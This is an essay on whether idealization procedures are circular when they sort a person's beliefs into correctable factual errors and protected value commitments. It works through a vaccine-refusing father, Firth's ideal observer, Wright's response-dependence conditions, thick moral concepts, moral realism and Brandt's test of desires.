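# Circularity in deciding which beliefs count as factual errors when idealizing a person's values

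## What it means to correct a person's beliefs before asking what they value

An idealization procedure is a method for working out what a person values. An idealizer imagines the person with better information or reasoning, asks what the person would want then, and takes the answer as the guide to the person's values. Philosophers have based theories of well-being and moral rightness on such procedures. Doctors use a rough version when they check whether a patient who refuses treatment has understood the facts. Political scientists estimate how people would vote if they knew more, economists try to separate what buyers want from what they buy by mistake, and AI researchers have discussed Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more.

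All of these idealizers have to decide which beliefs to correct. A factual error is a false belief about how things are, and the idealizer may replace it. A value commitment is a judgment about what matters or what ought to be done, and the idealizer should keep it, because overwriting it would impose values on the person instead of discovering theirs. Many beliefs are hard to classify as one or the other. Classifying them seems to require value judgments, possibly the same ones the idealizer hoped to discover, so critics suspect the whole method is circular.

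### Why false beliefs are the first to go

The method addresses a problem with the simple theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. People want some things only because they believe something false, and getting those things often does them no good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives this as the first reason for giving up the simple theory. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a young monk who began his training as a child and chooses to stay in the monastery, with no idea what life outside as a cook or a gardener would be like. Such cases motivate an informed-desire account, on which the best life for a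 person is the one they would want if they knew all the non-evaluative facts. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who have developed or endorsed such accounts.

Correcting false beliefs is the least disputed improvement an idealizer might make, because it seems to leave the person's ends alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice, not knowing that the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. Hardly anyone would say that you had imposed your taste in drinks. An idealizer who also makes the person calmer or more sympathetic has to explain why, for example, a calm person's wishes should count for more than an angry person's. That explanation requires some view about which states of mind are good, while bringing the lemonade seems to require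 no such view.

The philosopher David Enoch objects even to this modest step. He argues that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would be no defect. So if a person's desires are what make things good for that person, why improve the desires first? Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate grasp of what each option would be like, much as a taster cleanses the palate between flavors to find out which ice cream she prefers. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. On false beliefs, at least, Sobel seems to have the stronger argument. The woman wants a happy marriage to this man and no such marriage is available, which one can point out without assuming any standard of the good beyond her own desires.

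### The procedure as a schema

Write B for the person's beliefs and V for their values. Write S for the sorting rule, the standard by which the idealizer decides which beliefs to correct and which to protect. S gives each belief in B the mark "replace" or "keep". The idealizer swaps every belief with the mark "replace" for what she takes to be the truth, leaves V as it stands, and asks what the person would now want. Call the answer V*. Then

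V* = F(B, V, S)

where F is the person's own way of getting from beliefs and values to wishes. Two idealizers who study the same person start from the same B and V, and they can still reach different answers if they use different sorting rules.

S is easy to overlook because philosophers tend to express it with just an adjective, such as the parenthetical "non-evaluative" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Firth's ideal observer is similarly restricted, knowing every fact except the ethical ones. Such restrictions are needed because an idealizer who could add evaluative "facts" to B, such as that one ought to obey doctors, could produce almost any wish she liked. But they help only if the idealizer can tell which facts are evaluative.

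### A father who refuses a vaccine

Suppose a father will not let a pediatrician vaccinate his daughter against measles, mumps and rubella (the MMR vaccine). He loves her and wants her to be healthy. That belongs to V, and nobody questions it. He also believes that

- the vaccine causes autism;
- natural immunity is better;
- a parent's judgment outranks an official's.

The pediatrician wants to respect his real wishes, so she asks what he would want if he were informed. In this example, either of the two medical beliefs alone is enough to make him refuse, but if he held neither, concern for his daughter's health would lead him to accept. He would also follow whatever the health authority recommends if he gave up the belief about parents and officials.

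| Beliefs the pediatrician replaces | What the father would then want |
|---|---|
| None | No vaccination |
| Autism | No vaccination; he would rather his daughter got her immunity from the disease |
| Autism and natural immunity | Vaccination, as his own decision; he would still resent an official who ordered it |
| Parental judgment | Whatever the authority recommends, in spite of his fears |
| All three | Whatever the authority recommends, without the fears |

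The same man's "informed" wish can range from refusal to obedience, depending on which of his beliefs are corrected. If the pediatrician replaces his belief about parental judgment with deference to health authorities, the pediatrician must also choose which authority he should defer to, because they disagree. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that President Trump had ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and had publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism, while his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence of a link. The World Health Organization (WHO) has meanwhile urged national authorities to keep their immunization policies in line with the science.

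### The circularity argument

Set out in steps, the argument against the procedure runs as follows.

1. What an idealizer concludes about a person's values (V*) depends on the sorting rule S as well as on B and V.
2. So anyone who presents V* as the person's real values needs a reason for using S and not some rival rule.
3. To apply a sorting rule, the idealizer must decide of each belief whether it is factual at all, whether it is false and by what standard of evidence, and whether the person's value really rests on it.
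4. For some beliefs that affect V*, nobody can make all of these decisions without a value judgment.
5. The value judgment comes either from somebody else or from the person.
6. If it comes from somebody else, V* partly reflects that other person's values.
7. If it comes from the person, the idealizer relies either on the person's present values, which may themselves rest on errors, or on the corrected values, which only the finished procedure could supply.
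8. Therefore, for those beliefs, the idealizer must bring in outside values, trust values that may need correcting, or assume what she set out to find.

The father's case supports premise 1. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and his beliefs are a fair test of that premise.

Anyone correcting the father's beliefs must decide whether each one is factual at all. His belief about autism is factual. His belief about parents and officials looks like a value commitment, though he may hold it partly on factual grounds that are open to correction, such as that officials have been wrong before or that parents know their own children best. His belief that natural immunity is better is harder to classify. "Better" could mean that infection leaves longer-lasting protection, which an immunologist can check. It could mean better overall, which includes weighing that protection against the dangers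 of measles. Or he may think there is something good in a body's meeting a disease unaided. A belief is value-laden if it looks factual but its content or standard of proof depends partly on values. A pediatrician who treats the belief about immunity as a medical error may correct a mistake about antibodies and also remove an attitude to nature. Critics say the value judgment enters when she picks the reading. They are right, but in this case she can easily avoid guessing by asking him what he means.

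The next step is to decide whether the belief is false, and by what standard of evidence. Public health bodies have disagreed on this even for the belief that vaccines cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that studies had shown no link, wording that Good Morning America quoted. The agency replaced the page on November 19, 2025, and FactCheck.org criticized the change in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025). In the new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC maintains that its old statement lacked a basis in evidence because no research has excluded a link between autism and the vaccines that infants receive. Three weeks later, a WHO expert committee announced that it had examined 31 studies from 2010 to August 2025 and found no evidence of a causal link, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel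 reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The committee requires multiple high-quality studies before it will consider a causal link, as RED FM reported in *No link between vaccines and autism* (2025).

So the two bodies put the burden of proof on opposite sides. By the WHO committee's standard, the pediatrician replaces the father's belief with "the vaccine does not cause autism". By the American body's standard, she replaces it with "the vaccine may or may not cause autism", because failing to rule out a link doesn't justify certainty that there is one. In that case, what he would want depends on how he weighs a mere possibility of autism against the risk of measles.

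Critics find a value judgment at this step because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to err in one direction or the other. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. The objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because the pediatrician need not declare the belief true or false. She can give the father the best available estimate of the probability and let him weigh it using his own V.

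Some disagreements about standards also don't come down to values. Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation, in a CNN story that ran in The Atlanta Voice, objected that no study can show that one thing does not cause another. An official who demands such a study before rejecting a claim will never reject any. The CDC also applies its standards unevenly. On the MMR vaccine, it concedes that earlier reviewers found no association with autism and rated the evidence as strong, then discounts the studies because they are observational. Yet it cites a correlation between aluminum in vaccines and autism rates as grounds for more research. Its case is somewhat stronger for some other infant vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, called the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship. An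 idealizer who holds both sides to one standard will reach the WHO committee's answer on the vaccine this father fears, whatever she thinks about the rights of parents.

We still have to decide whether the father's refusal rests on the belief. He may refuse because he fears autism, or he may have come to fear autism because he already distrusted the people who recommend the vaccine, in which case a correction would change little. Experiments on correcting vaccine beliefs have had mixed results. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) tested three ways of countering vaccine myths and found that the corrections often strengthened the false beliefs and lowered people's intention to vaccinate a future child. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that accurate information weakened their participants' belief about autism but did not change their belief in severe side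 effects. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* reused some of the same texts and found the reverse pattern, with a very small effect.

Results like these are of limited use to an idealizer because they record how people react when someone tells them a fact, whereas the pediatrician wants to know what the father would want if he came to believe it. Where participants' beliefs barely changed, the results don't show what they would want if they believed the fact. Still, the experiments make it plausible that a person can have several reasons for refusing and still refuse after losing one of them.

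Ordinary psychology can partly predict how the father would respond without his fear of autism. But it may not settle the matter, because he might be as likely to drop his refusal as to justify it by his rights as a parent. In that case, the pediatrician has to make a value judgment about which response is more faithful to the man in her office.

### Kinds of circle

People who call idealization circular can have different complaints in mind. One is that its key terms are defined by each other. Suppose the pediatrician defines the father's real values as what he would want once free of error, and defines an error as any belief that keeps him from his real values. These definitions fit the view that he really values deference and his belief about parents and officials is an error, but they fit equally well with the view that he really values independence and the belief is not an error. Nothing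 in the definitions favors either view, so V* is undefined.

Circular justification can arise even when every term is clear. The pediatrician might have an explicit list of errors, but trust it only because it yields the right wish, and think the wish is right only because the list yields it. V* is then defined but unsupported. "He would thank me afterwards" is often circular in this way, because she herself created the attitude that would lead him to thank her.

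A process that feeds on its own output is another matter. The pediatrician could sort the beliefs once, ask the corrected father how he would sort them, use his answer for the next round, and carry on:

Sₙ₊₁ = the sorting rule that the father would choose after correction by Sₙ

This is not wrong in itself, since people often revise their standards of evidence in light of evidence, and each round here needs only the result of the previous one. The worry is that the process can settle at either of two stable end points, depending on which beliefs she corrects first. If she starts by correcting the two medical beliefs, the father still thinks that parents should judge, insists on doing the sorting himself, and keeps his third belief. If she starts by correcting all three, he leaves the sorting to officials, who see no reason to restore the third.

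A circle is vicious if a result depends on itself in a way that leaves the result undefined, unsupported or fixed in advance, and benign otherwise.

### Some value judgment, or the one in dispute

A result fixed in advance is harder to notice than the other two faults, because an idealizer can produce one with clear definitions and respectable evidence. Premise 4 requires only that the idealizer make some value judgment. The pediatrician makes many, including that she should weigh studies evenly, that she should not deceive the father, and that his daughter's health matters. The father can accept all of these without giving up anything he is defending, because he and the health authority disagree about who should decide.

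When the pediatrician marks the autism belief as false, she does not settle the disagreement over parental rights. A colleague who sided with the father on those rights could read the same 31 studies and mark the belief the same way. But if the pediatrician marks his belief about parents and officials as an error because she thinks officials know best, then deference was already in S before she looked at B or V. Her colleague would keep that belief and find that the informed father wants to decide for himself. Each would conclude that the father, properly informed, shares her own view. Premise 6 therefore covers two very different cases. Someone else's values shape V* in both, but they settle the outcome in advance only when the correction is a judgment on the disputed value.

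Enoch and several other critics suspect more generally that philosophers idealize desires to make the theory match what they already think is good for people. Sobel answers that anyone who wanted to rig the result would choose a better method, since it is so hard to know what a highly idealized person would want. That is a fair defense of a theory on which the person learns everything at once. It is much weaker in the case of the pediatrician, who has three beliefs to sort and can work out beforehand what result each way of sorting them will give.

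The same check applies to any idealizer, whether a philosopher, a hospital, a survey team or an AI system. It takes three questions, and the last needs some care, since an opponent may sort the beliefs differently because of the disputed value or merely because they misread the evidence.

1. Who sorts the beliefs?
2. By what standard?
3. Would a person with the opposite value sort them differently?

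## Firth's ideal observer, who knows every fact except the ethical ones

The American philosopher Roderick Firth faced the sorting problem in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that to call an act wrong is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every fact except the ethical ones. Firth was writing about right and wrong in general, whereas the pediatrician wants to know what one father values. But both have to keep value judgments out of the information they supply, and Firth relied on the word "non-ethical" to do it.

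### The definition and its limit

In Firth's definition, which Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, "X is P" means that any ideal observer would react to X in a certain way under certain conditions, where P is an ethical predicate such as "wrong". The definition concerns how such an observer would react, just as calling a glass "fragile" concerns what would happen if someone dropped it. Firth did not suppose that an ideal observer exists.

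The definition is also the same for every speaker. If a campaigner calls factory farming wrong and a farmer calls it acceptable, they make incompatible claims about how the same observer would react, so they really disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground, because theories that tie moral statements to somebody's state of mind often struggle to explain how two people can contradict each other.

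Firth's observer has these traits:

- omniscience about non-ethical facts;
- omnipercipience, the power to imagine all of those facts vividly, including how things feel to everyone affected;
- disinterestedness, or having no stake that favors one party;
- dispassionateness, or freedom from emotions such as jealousy that fasten on particular people;
- consistency;
- normality in all other respects.

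Suppose Firth had made her omniscient without exception. She would then know whether factory farming is wrong, and presumably she would disapprove of it exactly when she knew that it was. Add this to the definition, and the result is

factory farming is wrong ↔ she disapproves of it ↔ she knows it is wrong ↔ it is wrong

This chain holds if factory farming is wrong, and it holds just as well if factory farming is fine. The definition would leave the matter undefined. With the limit in place, and with N for all the non-ethical facts, the definition becomes

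factory farming is wrong ↔ an observer with the listed traits who knew N would disapprove of it

The right-hand side of the definition no longer depends on whether factory farming is wrong. Firth also had to keep the observer's reaction from making the definition circular. If "disapprove" meant "believe it to be wrong", the definition would contain the word he was defining, so he needed a reaction he could describe in psychological terms.

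Excluding ethical facts from the observer's knowledge also preserves the order of explanation Firth wanted. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Jason Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) places ideal observer theorists on the second side, since they hold that acts are right because the observer would approve of them. An observer who already knew the ethical facts would only be reporting which acts are right, and its approval would not make them right.

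Critics object that nobody can know how an omniscient being would feel. Kawall answers that we can often predict reactions we cannot share, as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation ourselves. He adds that the theorist is explaining what rightness is and need not ask anyone to use the observer to make decisions. This is a reasonable defense of Firth, but a doctor or researcher who idealizes actual people cannot use it, because she has to carry out the procedure and so must decide which statements belong in N.

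### Wright's conditions, and why color meets them

The British philosopher Crispin Wright asked when the judgments of well-placed people settle a matter, and when they merely detect what was so already. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his test, which begins with a formula:

If conditions C hold, then (x is red ↔ S judges that x is red)

Wright puts the condition C at the front of his formula because of cases like a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its color well, someone must turn on the light, and the chameleon then turns green. If we said that a thing is red when people would judge it red in good light, we would get the chameleon's present color wrong. Wright's formula avoids this error because it applies only once the light is on.

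Judgments settle the matter, on Wright's view, only if the formula meets four conditions.

1. Anyone who has the concept can know by reflection that the formula is true.
2. The theorist states C in substantial terms. She may not write "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. C does not presuppose the facts in question. This is the independence condition.
4. Nothing else explains better why the formula meets the first three conditions.

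The second condition matters because a "whatever it takes" clause would make the formula true of anything at all. A person with whatever it takes to count the stars correctly will get the number right, but her count does not determine how many stars there are. The fourth condition handles cases such as pain. People who judge that they are in pain are right, but only because they feel the pain directly, not because their judgment creates it.

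Color passes the test for circularity because we can check whether the viewer and viewing conditions are suitable without knowing the object's color. The viewer needs normal eyesight, attention and a grasp of the color concept, and should see the object close up and in full view, in the light found outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer day. "Normal" means statistically normal, so it doesn't implicitly mean "able to see colors correctly".

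Shape does not pass the test. To judge that something is pear-shaped, a person must look at it from several sides, and its shape must stay the same while she does. Including a constant shape among the requirements in C presupposes that the object already has a shape. Wright considers placing several observers around it at once, which might solve that problem, but measurements with a ruler would still override their judgments. People learn from experience that careful looking agrees with careful measuring, so the first condition fails too.

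*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, gives the philosopher Mark Johnston's objection to the verdict on color. John may believe that an apple is red because it is red. If we change "because it is red" to "because people in good conditions would judge it red", the explanation no longer seems to work, although the two should be interchangeable if Wright is right. Even if Johnston is right, the independence condition still constrains any definition based on ideal judgments. For an idealizer, it means that the sorting rule S must not presuppose V*, the informed wishes she is trying to find.

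The ban on "whatever it takes" clauses also rules out the phrase "free of error," which idealizers like to use, if "error" covers anything that might mislead a person about her values. Wright met the same problem when he considered whether a person's own judgment settles what she intends, provided that she is not deceiving herself. People can deceive themselves in endless ways, and a clause that excludes them all excludes every way of being wrong about one's intentions. He therefore removed the clause and presumed that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, such as a clash between what they say and what they do. An idealizer could likewise leave each belief alone until she has specific evidence against it, though people may still disagree about the evidence.

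### The morally suitable judge

Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge would examine Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no error of logic or non-moral fact, and pay full attention. But a callous person could do all this and see nothing wrong with the remark. Wright therefore added that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. This clause breaks the independence condition, since telling who is suitable requires knowing some moral facts. It also comes close to guaranteeing a correct verdict, which breaks the condition on substantial terms. Wright concluded that moral judgment differs from color judgment because a moral judge must meet conditions "the satisfaction of some of which is, irreducibly, a moral question."

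Firth's list contains no such clause. One can define omniscience or consistency without first saying which acts are wrong, so on a strict reading his definition meets both of the conditions that Wright's morally suitable judge violates. It has trouble with the first condition instead. An observer could know everything about pig farms, imagine it vividly, have no stake in the matter, never waver, and still not care about pigs. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" can sensibly doubt that this observer's indifference makes factory farming acceptable.

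Firth could exclude her as abnormal. But if "normal" means statistically normal, the verdict depends on how most people happen to feel about pigs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Simon Blackburn's objection that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would not become permissible, and people would just have got worse. Philosophers avoid the parallel problem for color by tying it to human eyes as they actually are, so that grass would stay green even if everyone's vision changed. Tying morality to people's actual attitudes in the same way would keep it from changing if people got worse, but it would also put today's attitudes to pigs beyond criticism. And if "normal" means decent, the theory again relies on a morally suitable judge.

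Some theorists openly require the observer to be virtuous. Kawall discusses this version and grants that it needs an independent account of the virtues. He thinks we can anticipate the observer's judgments by studying admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and set up a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. Few would object to Day as a guide on poverty, but an animal campaigner and a farmer would choose different people as guides on the treatment of pigs, and each would base the choice on the values in dispute.

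Disinterestedness has a similar gap, because the definition has to specify the group within which the observer is impartial. Ben-Moshe, whose less godlike observer comes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, admits that his theory presupposes a commitment to impartiality. He says he can't assume from the start that this impartiality covers all human beings, because that would be circular. He points out that even slaveholders try to be fair to one another, and argues that better information and sympathy can lead people to widen the group. His account shows how someone might come to include pigs, but anyone who writes "all sentient creatures" or "all humans" into the definition has already largely decided whether factory farming is wrong.

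Someone idealizing one person's values has an easier task than Firth because she doesn't need a morally suitable judge. She relies on the person's own values instead. A man who doesn't care about pigs may still not care about them once he knows the facts, and if so, the idealizer should report that. But she must keep moral assumptions out of the list of facts she gives him.

### Whether "cruel" can be taken apart

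Firth's limit requires a line between ethical and non-ethical facts, but thick concepts involve both. In *common themes* (2014), Thomas Hurka uses courage to explain how thick concepts differ from thin ones. A courageous act must involve facing danger or accepting a risk of harm, whereas a thin concept such as "good" leaves open what the thing is like. "Cruel" is also thick, because calling an act cruel both condemns it and gives some idea of what happened.

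The philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgments prescribe rather than describe, believed that such concepts can be separated into a description and an evaluation. "Cruel" combines a description, perhaps "knowingly causes deep suffering", with condemnation. People who did not share the condemnation could invent a neutral word for the description. If Hare is right, Firth can give the observer the description and leave her to supply any condemnation herself.

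Bernard Williams and Hare both denied that the world guides our use of thin concepts, as the philosopher Bergqvist notes. Williams thought that thick concepts, such as "cruel", are guided by the world and also give people reasons to act, and he doubted that anyone could separate these two features. John McDowell made the main argument for this in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981).

1. If "cruel" had a separate descriptive part, someone with no grasp of why people condemn cruelty could learn that part and apply it correctly to new cases.
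2. Cruel acts include beatings, jokes and silences, and they need have nothing in common that one could recognize without seeing what is objectionable about them.
3. So someone with no grasp of the condemnation would not know which new acts to include.
4. So "cruel" has no separate descriptive part.

Philosophers call the feature in step 2 shapelessness. Hilary Putnam gave examples of it in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who leads a gifted young person into debauchery and so wastes their talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. "Causes deep suffering" is therefore both too wide and too narrow as a definition of "cruel." Putnam also pointed out that historians use cruelty to explain events, such as a rebellion provoked by a ruler's cruelty. An observer who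 knows all the non-ethical facts ought to know why rebellions happen.

Blackburn, who thinks the parts can be separated, replied to McDowell that the things people find funny also have nothing in common except that they make people laugh, yet we can still distinguish amusement from the joke that causes it. If our attitudes determine which things we group together, we should expect someone who lacks the attitude to see no pattern in the group. Blackburn also thinks that speakers often convey the evaluation by their tone, so "fat" can be an insult or just a description of size, depending on who says it.

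Daniel Elstein and Hurka, in *From Thick to Thin* (2009), accept that the evaluation can lie deep inside a concept. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for something worth more than the harm. Applying this analysis requires an evaluation of what is worth the risk, but that takes only thin concepts such as "good" alongside ordinary description. *Common Themes* quotes an earlier version of the idea from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that notions of particular virtues, however indefinite, still refer to "Good" or "Well-being" as an ultimate standard. Hurka argues that without that reference we could not explain how courage differs from foolhardiness.

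Pekka Väyrynen goes further than either reply and denies that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning at all. In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), he argues that it usually comes from what speakers take for granted in conversation. Someone who sees nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality will not want to call a show lewd, but may be just as reluctant to say that it was not lewd, because saying either seems to accept that such displays are bad. If the condemnation were part of what people assert when they call a show lewd, saying that the show was not lewd should be a good way to reject that condemnation.

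Elstein and Hurka have the most convincing answer to Putnam's example of a surgeon who amputates without anesthesia. The amputation was not cruel, because saving the patient was worth the pain, and "worth the pain" is an evaluation within the concept of cruelty. But their answer also counts against Hare's simpler proposal that a neutral synonym could replace "cruel". If "cruel" means something like "causes suffering that its purpose does not justify", no neutral synonym will pick out all and only the cruel acts, although Firth can still separate the concept's factual and evaluative parts.

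### What to tell the observer about factory farms

Suppose a campaigner believes that factory farming is cruel. The table shows what Firth could tell his observer if the factual and ethical parts of "cruel" can be separated, and if they cannot.

| Statement | If the parts come apart | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Some farms keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn around in | Tell her | Tell her |
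| The sows feel pain and distress | Tell her | Tell her, unless "distress" is thick too |
| Crates make it easier to manage many sows with few workers | Tell her | Tell her |
| The savings do not justify the suffering | Withhold it | Withhold it |
| Factory farming is cruel | Tell her the descriptive ingredients and withhold the rest | Withhold all of it or tell her all of it |

The philosophers' dispute affects the last row. If Firth tells the observer that factory farming is cruel, he tells her that it is bad in at least one respect, and her disapproval no longer shows anything. If he doesn't tell her and McDowell is right, he may seem to withhold a truth that she cannot work out from neutral descriptions.

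The observer loses less than it seems, because even if cruelty is shapeless, meaning that no neutral formula covers every cruel act, a single farm can still be described completely in neutral terms, down to what each sow feels and what each worker intends. Firth's observer has that description for every farm in the world. If seeing the cruelty takes an evaluative outlook, she can bring her own, as the campaigner did when he first visited a farm. In the case of the rebellion, she would likewise know about each flogging and how the people who rose up felt about it. Firth can therefore withhold thick verdicts from her whoever wins the argument about meaning. But he cannot guarantee that she brings the outlook needed to see cruelty, which is the problem of the morally suitable judge again.

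Real idealizers cannot supply every fact, so they must choose which to include, and thick concepts influence their choices. A campaigner would begin with the crates and say "confined", while a farmer might begin with the shelter from weather and predators and say "housed". Each could make only true statements, use no moral words, and still push the listener in one direction. An idealizer can reduce this effect by including the details that either side asks for, in words that both accept.

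In many cases the idealizer can also let the person whose beliefs she is correcting decide whether a thick word such as "cruel" applies. Ben-Moshe discusses John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Writing in 1788, Newton imagined a defender of the slave trade who admits that the treatment of enslaved women would be cruel in Europe, but says that African women have no idea of the finer feelings. Newton, who had lived among the people of Sherbro in West Africa, rejected this claim and recalled many instances of modesty and delicacy. The defender refuses to call the treatment cruel because he has a false belief about what the women could feel. The idealizer can replace that belief without a theory of thick concepts, because the defender has already said that he would call the same treatment cruel in Europe.

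A farmer who thinks that sows feel almost nothing is in the same position. But another farmer may know what they feel and think that cheap food justifies it. He and the campaigner may agree about everything that happens in the shed, so an idealizer could mark his belief that the farm is not cruel as a factual error only by siding with the campaigner on how much a sow's suffering matters. An idealizer with the farmer's values would mark the campaigner's belief as the error instead.

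### Values and the responses they merit

McDowell and David Wiggins saw no need to keep moral language out of the ideal conditions. Ben-Moshe classes their view as a normative kind of response-dependence, in which what is right depends on warranted responses and not merely on the responses people would have. McDowell compared values with colors but noted that a thing is red if it is disposed to look red, whereas a thing is fearful only if it merits fear. Many harmless spiders frighten people but are not fearful in this sense. Likewise, cruel acts are those that merit a certain kind of horror.

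This is circular, because one has to use one's sense of what is cruel to say which acts merit that horror. McDowell and Wiggins accept the circle because they are not trying to define values for someone who has none. In *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), Wiggins describes properties and responses as coming in pairs, like the funny and amusement. We explain the funny through amusement, and explain amusement as a response to what is funny. People who already laugh at things can still use each to improve the other, by comparing jokes and noticing what a weak one lacks. We also learn from this circular explanation that nobody could understand humor without ever being amused.

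This seems defensible as an account of what values are, and the circularity is harmless because the two philosophers had not promised to define anything that it leaves undefined. Firth did promise a definition, so he could not have defended circularity in the same way.

The account is little help to someone who has to sort beliefs. The campaigner says that the crates merit horror, and the farmer says that horror at the crates is sentimental. Both apply the account correctly, and each can explain why the other's response is unwarranted. If the idealizer marks one of them as mistaken because his response is unwarranted, she is sorting by her own sense of what is warranted, and the circularity that was harmless in the theory determines her result in advance.

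The account is more useful within a single outlook. Suppose the farmer is horrified to see a dog kept in a crate that size, and can't name a difference between the animals that he thinks is important. The idealizer can ask him whether his lack of horror at the sows is warranted by his own standards. He may change his mind about the sows, or he may decide that he was too sentimental about the dog. Wiggins's method of comparison gives him a reason to reconsider, but the idealizer should not choose the outcome for him.

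### If moral mistakes are mistakes of fact

So far, the campaigner's belief has counted as a value commitment wherever it went beyond the particulars. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. If it is such a fact that factory farming is wrong, a farmer who denies this has a false belief. An idealizer who may correct factual errors would then seem entitled to correct this one.

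Moral realists avoid one circularity that Firth faced. He defined ethical facts by his observer's reactions, so he had to hide those facts from her. Realists do not define rightness this way, so they can give her the moral facts. They might still use her reactions as evidence of what is right. But to trust her on moral questions, they would need some independent check on her reactions, which would require knowing some of the answers already.

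The idealizer has the same difficulty with the farmer. She must know the truth to replace his belief with it. If she knows it, she can say whether factory farming is wrong without asking what the farmer would want after correction. If she is mistaken, she will replace his belief with her own error and report the result as his informed view. Being a realist doesn't help her tell which situation she is in. She could express her uncertainty as a probability, as the pediatrician could with the risk of autism, but the pediatrician has studies to base her number on. The campaigner and the farmer would disagree about the probability for the same reasons that they disagree about the farm.

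Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, sets out what realists would have to show before moral error could work like other error. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, a camera was faulty or someone misused it. If moral beliefs represent facts in this way, every moral disagreement not due just to vagueness must involve a defect in somebody's thinking. Wright grants that many do, since people are often ignorant, confused or prejudiced, but he doubts that all of them must, and gives disagreement about the moral status of animals as one example.

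Wright also asks what moral facts explain apart from moral beliefs. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright can find no comparable effects of a moral obligation unless somebody first recognizes the obligation. Some realists reply that moral facts are complicated natural facts, or rest on the will of God, and Wright admits that his argument does not count against these views. But if moral facts have no effects that are independent of moral beliefs, an idealizer can consult only people's moral opinions, which are what she is trying to check.

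Moral beliefs can be true or false without realism. Wright suggests that a moral belief might count as true if someone could justify it in some state of information and it would stay justified however much that information improved. He calls this superassertibility. It resembles an idealization procedure applied to a belief, and it also needs a sorting rule, since "justified" means justified by some set of moral standards. Wright leaves open whether everyone's standards would converge as they improved or would remain local to a culture. But he says that, without realism, people can recognize moral progress only "from within a committed moral point of view."

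An idealizer who wants to correct moral mistakes has to rely on her own moral views, whether or not she is a moral realist. She doesn't need to when a moral belief rests on a nonmoral claim she can check, such as the slave trader's claim about what African women could feel. Wright lists ignorance and confusion among the common causes of moral disagreement, and the idealizer can correct both without knowing whether factory farming is wrong.

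## Brandt's test of desires by science and logic

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted a test that works with the knowledge people actually have, since no real person could be given every non-ethical fact, as Firth's imaginary observer was. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed confronting a person's desires with the available facts and calling a desire rational if it survives. He named this "cognitive psychotherapy", although he did not mean any particular school of therapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt drew on clinical research in which therapists changed patients' behavior partly by confronting them with facts. Brandt adopted that technique but left out most of the others.

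Brandt wanted to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired". He thought philosophers could use the new phrase to make every important point they had made with the old one, and that people could then investigate the good with psychology and evidence. The replacement would achieve nothing if he had to use "good", or some other value word, to explain which desires are rational, so he needed a test with no values in it.

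### How the test works

Facts affect what people want as a means to something else. A man who wants a ladder to mend his roof stops wanting it when he learns that the roof is sound. Brandt made the bolder claim that facts can also change intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. A person can test whether a desire or aversion is intrinsic by setting aside all thought of consequences and seeing whether she still has it.

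Suppose a woman has dreaded dogs since one bit her when she was four. Brandt's test would go roughly like this.

1. She collects information. She may use whatever the science of her day accepts, facts for which there is public evidence, and the principles of logic. Statistics on dog bites qualify, and so does the good record of her neighbor's spaniel.
2. She keeps the items that are relevant, meaning those that would affect her dread if she thought about them.
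3. She brings these to mind as vividly as she can, again and again, at a suitable time, perhaps when she sees the spaniel coming.
4. She does so free of some other influences. Nobody she looks up to may sway her by prestige, call the fear silly, reward or punish her, or put her into an artificial state such as deep relaxation.
5. If the dread would fade, it is irrational. If it would survive, it is rational, as is any new desire that the facts would produce.

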